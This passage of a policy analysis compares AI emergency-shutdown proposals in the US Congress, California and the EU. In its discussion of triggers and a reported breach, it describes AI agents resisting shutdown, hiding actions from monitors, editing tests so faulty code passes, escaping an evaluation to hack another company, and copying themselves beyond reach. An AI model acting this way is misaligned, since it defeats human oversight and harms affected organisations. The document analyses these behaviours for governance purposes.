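Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Its $100 million threshold for computing costs is based on market rates for cloud computing, so a company wouldn't fall below it merely by training on its own cheaper chips. The $500 million revenue threshold counts what the company and its affiliates earned from the system in the previous calendar year.

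The revenue test spares small firms, but if officials apply it model by model, it could also exempt the developer of a high-earning new model during the model's first months, when people know least about it. For example, if a model went on sale in March 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, its developer would stay outside the law until January 2028 because the model had no revenue in 2026. Officials could close this gap by counting revenue from the company's earlier models or by rewriting the definitions, which the bill requires them to update every year.

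A company within the law would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. These are standing duties. The emergency power begins when one of four things happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
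- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

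The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself covers much more, because only its second trigger requires any harm. For example, coding agents sometimes edit a test so that a faulty program appears to pass it. Nobody intended that goal, so the fourth trigger could apply, even though programmers treat the problem as a nuisance and just try again. The bill therefore lets officials act too early, whereas a trigger based on some researchers' definition of loss of control, a state that is nearly impossible to reverse, would work too late.

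The Cato Institute wants any emergency power over AI to have objective triggers, ratification by the legislature and a narrow scope. Deaths and dollar amounts are objective, or nearly so, but a model's "intention" is not, because researchers disagree about whether models have intentions. Lieu and Moran could answer most of this objection by tying the fourth trigger to an event that outsiders can check, such as unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers.

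Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill does assign the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The officials he must consult cannot veto the order.

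The Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing rules for companies, the department must also consider requiring milder steps than a shutdown: slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, suspending it, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These steps are the most sensible part of the bill, because they let officials start with a mild response when they are unsure how serious an incident is. But the department only has to *consider* them. If it never requires companies to build them, officials may have no option except a full shutdown, even when their concern is modest.

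One of the listed actions would let the Secretary, after an incident, order a company to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, even if the account holder had nothing to do with the incident. The company would have to notify users of the order as far as practicable, but only the company could ask for a review, and a company under investigation has little reason to challenge an order on behalf of one customer.

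### Review, duration and penalties

If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable and would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it filed at that deadline, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to decide, and failing to decide would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit until 30 April. An appeals court can usually suspend an agency's order while it hears the case. But when Anthropic asked the same court in March 2026 to suspend the Pentagon's designation, the judges took until 8 April to refuse. A model that has been offline for a month may have lost many of its customers.

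The order itself has no end date. The Secretary must report to Congress on what prompted it, but Congress doesn't vote on the order. It therefore fails Cato's second test and shares the main defect of the letter that withdrew Anthropic's models in June. That letter stayed in effect until the official who wrote it changed his mind.

If an order targets a single model, requiring a judge with access to the company's system logs to renew it every two weeks would probably be a better check than requiring the legislature to ratify it. Members of Congress can judge whether the country faces an emergency, but they are poorly placed to interpret one company's logs, and they would be voting on the fortunes of a named business with rivals and lobbyists. A vote would make more sense if officials wanted to suspend a whole class of models.

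A company that ignored an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The fines would give the proposal "some serious teeth", as Fox News wrote in *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*, but mainly against smaller companies. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the top fine would be nearly 15 times its daily income. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might rationally pay the fine for a week while its lawyers argued. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

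The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report, but read literally, it might also excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency.

PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee, and it had not become law by December 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Lieu and Moran would then have to reintroduce it.

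### Would the bill have covered the breach?

OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model inside a structured test, and each of those facts gives the company an argument.

Nobody outside OpenAI could buy the model, so it had no revenue. If the department had to apply the $500 million test to that model alone, the bill would not cover it. But the bill can also be read to cover an unreleased model once its company qualifies through another model. OpenAI's released products would make the company a "covered entity", and the definition of a covered *system* mentions only the cost of the computing. The second reading is better if the purpose is safety, but a judge could accept either, and a company facing a shutdown would argue for the first.

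The exclusion for testing is harder for the government to overcome. Its purpose is sound, because developers should look for dangerous behaviour and shouldn't risk a shutdown each time they find some. OpenAI would say that the agents did everything during an evaluation. The government would answer that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked a real company, and that the bill defines "red-teaming" as taking place in a controlled environment, which this one plainly was not. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor requires to be controlled.

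If the government won both arguments, it could fairly easily find a trigger, because the agents concealed what they were doing and OpenAI had not intended them to break into another company to learn about a scoring system. The breach killed nobody, though, and the damage would have had to reach $100 million to count.

The order would still have come late. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report, more than three weeks after the attack began. By then OpenAI had moved to contain the agents. The Secretary may act only once an incident "has occurred", so he could not have issued an order beforehand, even if an inspector had noticed the message board filling up.

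The poor fit is understandable, because the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A revised bill could exclude only tests that stay inside their environment, apply to any model a large developer is running, and require a report within two or three days.

### California's plan

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build an off switch and submit to outside safety audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law defines catastrophic risk by 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar threshold. Senate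 Bill 53 requires companies to report critical incidents to the state, but its reporting threshold is so high that an incident like the Hugging Face breach might not qualify.

Newsom changed course after the summer's breaches. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law. These included a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works, and a requirement that companies report a range of loss-of-control incidents. The order did not itself give anyone the power to shut down a model.

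*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends requiring companies to develop verified plans for shutting their models down and giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and Governor Newsom released it on 18 November. The state would use the shutdown power as a last resort, when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

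UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out how an order would work:

1. Officials must have evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model. UA.News gives the standard as "compelling evidence".
2. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but must obey in the meantime.
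3. Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that will remove the threat.
4. They must withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates, identifies lessons and updates the state's safety guidance.

Suppose a company's agents begin attacking hospital networks, and the company insists it needs a day to find the fault. The state would first have to consider whether cutting off the agents' internet access would be enough. If so, an order to switch off the whole model would be unlawful, and the company could show a judge why. Under the federal bill, the company could argue only that the order was disproportionate, which is a looser test.

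The requirement of imminence and the duty to withdraw the order also meet Cato's objection better than anything in the federal bill. But officials would decide for themselves when the danger had passed, and California's pandemic emergency lasted almost three years. It would be safer if the order expired after a fixed period unless the state persuaded a judge to extend it.

The investigation afterwards is a good idea that few emergency laws include, and Rossiter would have recognised it as a way to hold those who used the power to account. It would be less useful if the Office of Emergency Services also issued the order, because the office would then be investigating itself. The legislature could avoid this by giving the investigation to another body, perhaps with an opposition chair, as Ackerman proposed.

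### Capping recursive self-improvement

The report's most far-reaching recommendation would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

A cap of this kind would be a standing power that might last for years. It would be based on a forecast that AI-led research could soon move faster than people can supervise. The case for it is that a shutdown order would come too late if the dangerous step happened inside a laboratory over a few weeks, unseen from outside. Someone who accepts Barnett's argument about a closing window will find this convincing.

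A cap on AI-run research would be hard to write. Suppose a company uses 40 per cent of its research computing for experiments that AI agents design and run, and the state sets a limit of 20 per cent. The company could have an engineer approve each batch of experiments with one click and report that humans now lead the work. If the state counted that work anyway, the cap would also restrict ordinary engineers who use a model to write and check code, and it would stop some research on making models safer. A cap also limits how people may conduct research, so it is closer to a restriction on inquiry than an order to withdraw a faulty product is. Requiring disclosure would burden companies far less, and the state would need the information disclosed to choose a sensible limit, so the legislature would do well to start with disclosure.

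### One state and everybody else's model

Most users of a Californian company's model live outside California. A state order to shut the model down would cut off people in Ohio and Japan who cannot vote in California. The state could reply that the danger would also extend beyond its borders, and that it is regulating companies on its own territory. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states, so out-of-state effects alone would probably not defeat a shutdown order. Congress could still override the state by passing a law.

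A proposed ballot measure for a California AI Safety Commission tried to deal with this in its text. It would have covered large companies that had their main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. It would have exempted activity wholly outside the state that had no material connection to Californian users, facilities or staff. The measure did not reach the November 2026 ballot. That may have been fortunate even for supporters of a commission, because rules for frontier AI will need amending often, and California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by voters unless the law itself allows it.

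The November report has no legal force until the legislature acts on it, so in December 2026 no California official could order a model shut down under the proposed scheme. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's response was encouraging but careful, with its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcoming the report's contribution on issues like independent evaluation, according to CalMatters.

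### Acting before a hearing

Both plans would require a company to obey a shutdown order before it could contest it. Due process normally requires a hearing first, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for more than a century.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone putrid. The warehouse refused, and the city stopped deliveries to the building. The company argued that there was time for a hearing because frozen poultry threatens nobody while it sits in storage. The Court held that the city could destroy bad food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and officials who had destroyed sound food would have to pay for it.

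That remedy is much weaker today. Companies generally can't sue the federal government for damages over its officials' discretionary judgments, so a company whose model turned out to be harmless might win its case and still recover no damages. Whether it could claim compensation for a taking is a separate question.

The Court gave a fuller test in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), which lets the government seize property without a prior hearing if the seizure is directly necessary to an important public interest, if there is a special need for very prompt action, and if a responsible official orders it under the standards of a narrowly drawn statute. Seizing a model that is attacking a power grid would satisfy the first two conditions. The third depends on how well the legislature has written the law.

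*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the most useful precedent because the statute in that case closely resembled these proposals. Congress had required federal inspectors to halt surface mining immediately when it created an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine owners objected that inspectors could close them down without first holding a hearing. The Court upheld the law, noting that the statute defined imminent danger by objective criteria, which reduced the risk of mistakes, and that owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

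| | Danger required | First decision on relief | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 mining law | Imminent | Within five days | After 30 days, unless officials hold a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None, once an incident has occurred | Within five days, and silence means no | No date |
| California's plan | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control | When a court rules on an injunction | When the danger has passed |

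H.R. 9917 copies the mining law's five-day period, but it lets an order stand if the official does nothing, whereas under the mining law the order lapsed. The bill also doesn't require the danger to be continuing. The Secretary could issue an order on 4 August about an attack that had ended on 13 July, and it would be hard to show a special need for very prompt action. A court would probably uphold the bill as a whole, since it would ask whether the procedures could *ever* be fair, but it might strike down an order against a company that had already fixed its problem.

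California's plan fits the precedents better, though "a serious risk of loss of human control" is far vaguer than the danger a mine inspector looks for. The report would give state officials somewhat better evidence than Commerce had shown anyone in June, because independent evaluators would have access to the models and send the state their unredacted findings. If the judge can read the same findings, a hearing two or three days after the order would be a real check on it.

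### What a shutdown order cannot reach

Most of today's AI agents are fairly simple programs that send requests to a model on a company's servers and act on the answers. An order to shut down the model would quickly stop every agent that depends on it, wherever the agents' own programs are running.

A shutdown power would fail against copies on other people's machines, whether the developer published the weights, a thief took them or the model copied itself. H.R. 9917 directs officials to consider how a model's weights are available when they decide what the law covers, but covering a model does not retrieve copies that others already hold. The Californian report accepts that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language account, *California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies*.

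*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the electricity to an AI system both quickly and lawfully. The paper suggests that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to locate the system. Data centres also have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. It is also unclear who has the legal authority to order a power cut. If a company would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

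Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism applies to both plans discussed here, though somewhat less to California's than to the federal bill. California's plan would make developers work out with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. It would also have independent bodies regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

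Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that kill switches would be effective and fears that they would create a false sense of security. He is right about their effectiveness when a model's weights are open or stolen, but mostly wrong when only the developer runs the model, as in the Hugging Face breach. A shutdown power that works in only some emergencies can still be worth having.

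His second point is stronger. Officials who believe they can always shut a model down may allow riskier models onto the market, and companies may spend less on preventing escapes. The agents at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated from one another, and people at the company presumably felt safe for a while because of it. An off switch that nobody has tested under realistic conditions deserves the same suspicion, so the law should require independent testing. H.R. 9917 would provide for audits to check that a company had obeyed an order, but those would take place after the emergency had begun.

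### The people who were using it

A shutdown also hurts people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic switched off two models on the evening of 12 June, customers had no time to prepare, and at least one customer, Legion LegalTech, feared for its survival. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about business continuity under the Lieu and Moran bill.

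Shutting down a model becomes more dangerous as organisations hand over more work to it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters and to check prescriptions for harmful combinations of drugs. If the model stops, doctors can write the letters themselves, though patients will wait longer to go home. Losing the prescription check is more serious, because the pharmacists who used to do it may have moved to other jobs. A regulator that saw only the incident at the developer would not know about these effects on the hospital when it signed the order.

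H.R. 9917 partly addresses this problem. Officials writing the rules must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and they may require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would often be the best response if the fault is new to the current one, because it keeps customers such as hospitals running and costs the developer much less than a full shutdown. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken order would not destroy the model.

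Cato's third demand, for a narrow scope, makes the most sense here. An order should name one model and, where possible, one capability, and it should not cover a company's other products just because they share a brand or a building. A legislature could add an exception that gives customers a day or two to switch services if a sudden loss of access would endanger lives. The exception would have to be dropped if the model was attacking hospitals. In most other cases, letting a known hospital keep using the model briefly on a monitored account would add very little danger.

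## New supervisory bodies in the European Union and the United States

An official who has only hours to decide whether to shut down an AI model depends on people who already know the model and its maker. The European Union has made its executive, the European Commission, responsible for building that knowledge. A bill in Congress would give the job to a new official in the Commerce Department and a group of licensed private assessors. The White House has so far relied on promises from the companies and on a task force with no stated legal powers.

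### The Commission and the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, using standing powers.

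Four articles set out those powers, roughly in the order in which a case would unfold:

1. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because the documents do not settle whether the company has complied or because a systemic risk needs investigating. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
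3. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

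Suppose the Act's panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office that a new model gives useful help with nerve agents. The office asks for the company's test results, finds them insufficient, and has outside chemists question the model. If they confirm the warning, the Commission can ask the company to block such answers. If the company offers to do this before anyone orders it to, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.

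Article 93 is worded most loosely for its harshest measure, withdrawal. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but for a withdrawal the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably add a stricter test, because proportionality is a general requirement of EU law, but the drafters should have written one into the article.

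Article 94 applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, officials must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply.

The company can then challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. The measure stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it. The Act calls even a withdrawal a "request", but a court would probably treat it as binding because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it. The Commission might still argue that a request is not a decision the company can challenge. If the company challenges a fine, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

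The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the top daily fine under the AI Kill Switch Act.

No fine or withdrawal under these powers appears to have become public by December 2026, so one has to judge them mainly from the Act's text. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act mainly regulates products on the market, so the Commission would have had a much weaker basis for acting on the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. A company that withdraws a model from Europe can also keep using it in California.

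### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act.

A company's duties would grow with its size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. If its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, it would have to retain a licensed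 "independent verification organization" to assess it continuously.

The reporting duty is a clear improvement on the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach by 23 July instead of 4 August. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control, require no harm, but that the government could still act only on large events.

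The licensed assessors would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time. This would stop the company from negotiating over a draft before the regulator sees it. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

The standard they would apply is harder to defend. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. If we value a life at about $13 million, roughly as US transport officials do, the expected loss of life is $260 million and the model passes easily. Waldron's question about whose security is at stake applies here, because the benefits go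 largely to the company and its customers, while the victims could be anyone. A licensing regime could reasonably cap the risk as well.

The Secretary would have emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

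- He must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time, he must explain why in writing.
- The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. He has 30 days from the request to decide.
- The order lapses by 15 April at the latest unless he replaces it with a final one, which requires written findings.
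- A final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it as often as he likes, but each time he must make a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

Congress would receive each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders with any necessary redactions. These rules are much better than those in the Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no end date. Their main weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the challenger claimed that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A company that believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the president might therefore have to wait six weeks before a court could hear that claim.

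The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter like June's if officials admitted they were acting on such a risk, but they could instead cite foreign espionage or, as Lutnick did in June, give no explanation.

### The dispute over state law

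The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It isn't clear whether a law already in force counts as new. The sponsors evidently think it can, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

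Developers would rather follow one set of rules than several, and a single federal regulator could build up more expertise than three state offices. The objection is that states have so far done what Congress has not. California's plan for independent bodies to test whether a model can resist shutdown would probably fall under the ban on state auditing rules, although a bare state power to order a shutdown might survive. The ban in H.R. 9925 has no expiry date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision.

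In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan may soon not need his agreement, because her party won majorities in both houses in November and H.R. 9925 will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January. A federal minimum that states may exceed seems better while nobody knows which rules work, even though large developers would in practice have to follow the strictest state's law.

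### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. One promise, plainly a response to the summer's breaches, is to ensure that the companies' models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

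The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It names no government auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. It still has a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise of an outside audit as deceiving consumers. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

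Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, so its recommendations would be due around the start of February 2027.

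Trump's announcement stated no authority for the Force, and nothing published at its launch gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Its influence comes from the powers its members and their colleagues already hold. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that in November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise AI cases and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

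Michael, who had pushed for Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. SBS News's Korean account of the interview adds that he cited the June order as an example and compared companies asking for regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car.

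The Cato Institute argues that companies that make agreements under such threats are not acting voluntarily. No statute specifies when a company has broken its agreement, which agency decides, or what penalty follows, and officials need not publish reasons that a company could challenge. Cato goes too far in concluding that companies cannot use the courts, since Anthropic persuaded a judge to strike down one of the Pentagon's measures. But that took almost six months and produced an unusually full record of what officials had said.

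A defender of the administration could reply that every regulator negotiates while able to impose penalties, as the Commission does when it accepts a company's commitments under Article 93. But companies negotiating with the Commission know the largest fine they face and which duties they must have broken to be fined. In the United States, a company may lose its foreign customers for failing to "cooperate", a word with no legal definition, so it has every reason to agree to things that Congress never asked of it.

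### Expertise, capture and secrecy

All of these overseers will struggle to hire, because AI companies pay researchers far more than governments do, and to keep up, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly. The AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts for particular evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would move most of the technical work to private assessors, but someone in government would still have to judge whether they are competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts the under secretary's many duties with how little the bill says about the office itself. The under secretary would have to finish three sets of rules within 180 days. The fees that companies pay would cover only the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the work every year.

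Borrowing experts from the industry makes regulatory capture more likely, where an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies care intensely about a rule that most voters never hear of. In September 2026 Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slower pace by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Stigler would answer that they seek rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds reduce that danger, since the most expensive duties fall on the largest companies.

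Capture can also happen without lobbying, when regulators rely on what companies tell them. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry, as an example to follow, but the precedent is not entirely reassuring. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton later chaired, let the five largest American investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By the end of 2008 one had failed, two had sold themselves to other banks, and the remaining two had become a more strictly regulated kind of company.

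The FRONTIER Act's assessors could develop the same weakness as the credit-rating agencies of that period, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Very few developers would meet the highest threshold, so an assessor that lost one client might lose much of its income. The bill offers some protection, since the under secretary could license only assessors who show that they are independent of the industry, and would have to revoke the licence of one that missed a serious failure. Congress's audit office would also report every year on the assessors' independence. But the bill gives assessors immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and it lets each developer choose its own assessor. Having the under secretary assign the assessors and pay them from a levy on the industry would be safer.

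Promoting a technology while regulating it also causes trouble, as the Atomic Energy Commission's experience with nuclear power showed. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar double role, since it must keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting the public.

Secrecy helps captured regulators avoid scrutiny, but some secrecy is unavoidable, as it was with the unrepaired jailbreak in June. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests but requires the company to publish a redacted copy within 30 days and justify its redactions. Officials who suspect that a company has redacted too much can have the under secretary compare the two versions. This is a fair compromise. The Force has no comparable rule, and an intelligence chief is an odd choice to make its work more open.

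### The president and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from politics by letting the president remove their commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled for him by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

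Chief Justice Roberts held that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*, 2026). He reasoned that only officials whom the president can remove "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). He gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of bodies that do not necessarily hold executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court ruled against the administration over its firing of a Federal Reserve official, but only because the administration had not let her argue her case first (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

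An AI regulator that issued licences, fines or shutdown orders would almost certainly hold executive power, so the president could dismiss its heads at will. The ruling doesn't affect the FRONTIER Act's basic design, because presidents could always dismiss a commerce secretary. But it prevents Congress from fixing the design by moving the emergency power to a commission whose members are protected from dismissal at will, like the one it created for atomic energy in 1946.

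Roberts's argument is especially strong for AI. An official who can shut down a service that hundreds of millions of people use should answer to someone they elected, and a board that nobody can remove may listen mainly to the industry. But a president could order a shutdown to punish a critic or block one to protect a friend, and could fire a regulator who refused. The Commission is not fully independent either. The AI Office is one of its departments, and the commissioners above it have to consider trade with the United States, whose president threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

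Congress can still keep some of the work outside the president's control. It could require a judge to approve each renewal of a shutdown order, since presidents cannot dismiss federal judges. It could also assign fact-finding to a congressional office that could inspect models and publish its results but not issue orders. A president could still ignore the findings, but the public would be able to see that. Roberts seems to allow for such an office, writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions".

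The ruling also makes the dispute over state law more important. *Slaughter* concerns only federal officials, so California can still create an AI regulator whom no president can fire. If Congress displaced the state rules on audits and incident reports, it would leave that work to a federal under secretary whose superior the president can fire at will.

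## Public ownership of AI companies

A regulator needs legal grounds to stop an AI company from releasing a model, but an owner with half the votes can have the board block the release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give the public that control, and on 18 June 2026, six days after the export order against Anthropic, he introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock. President Trump has discussed smaller, voluntary stakes, and others have proposed that governments pay for or run the development of advanced AI.

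### The stock tax

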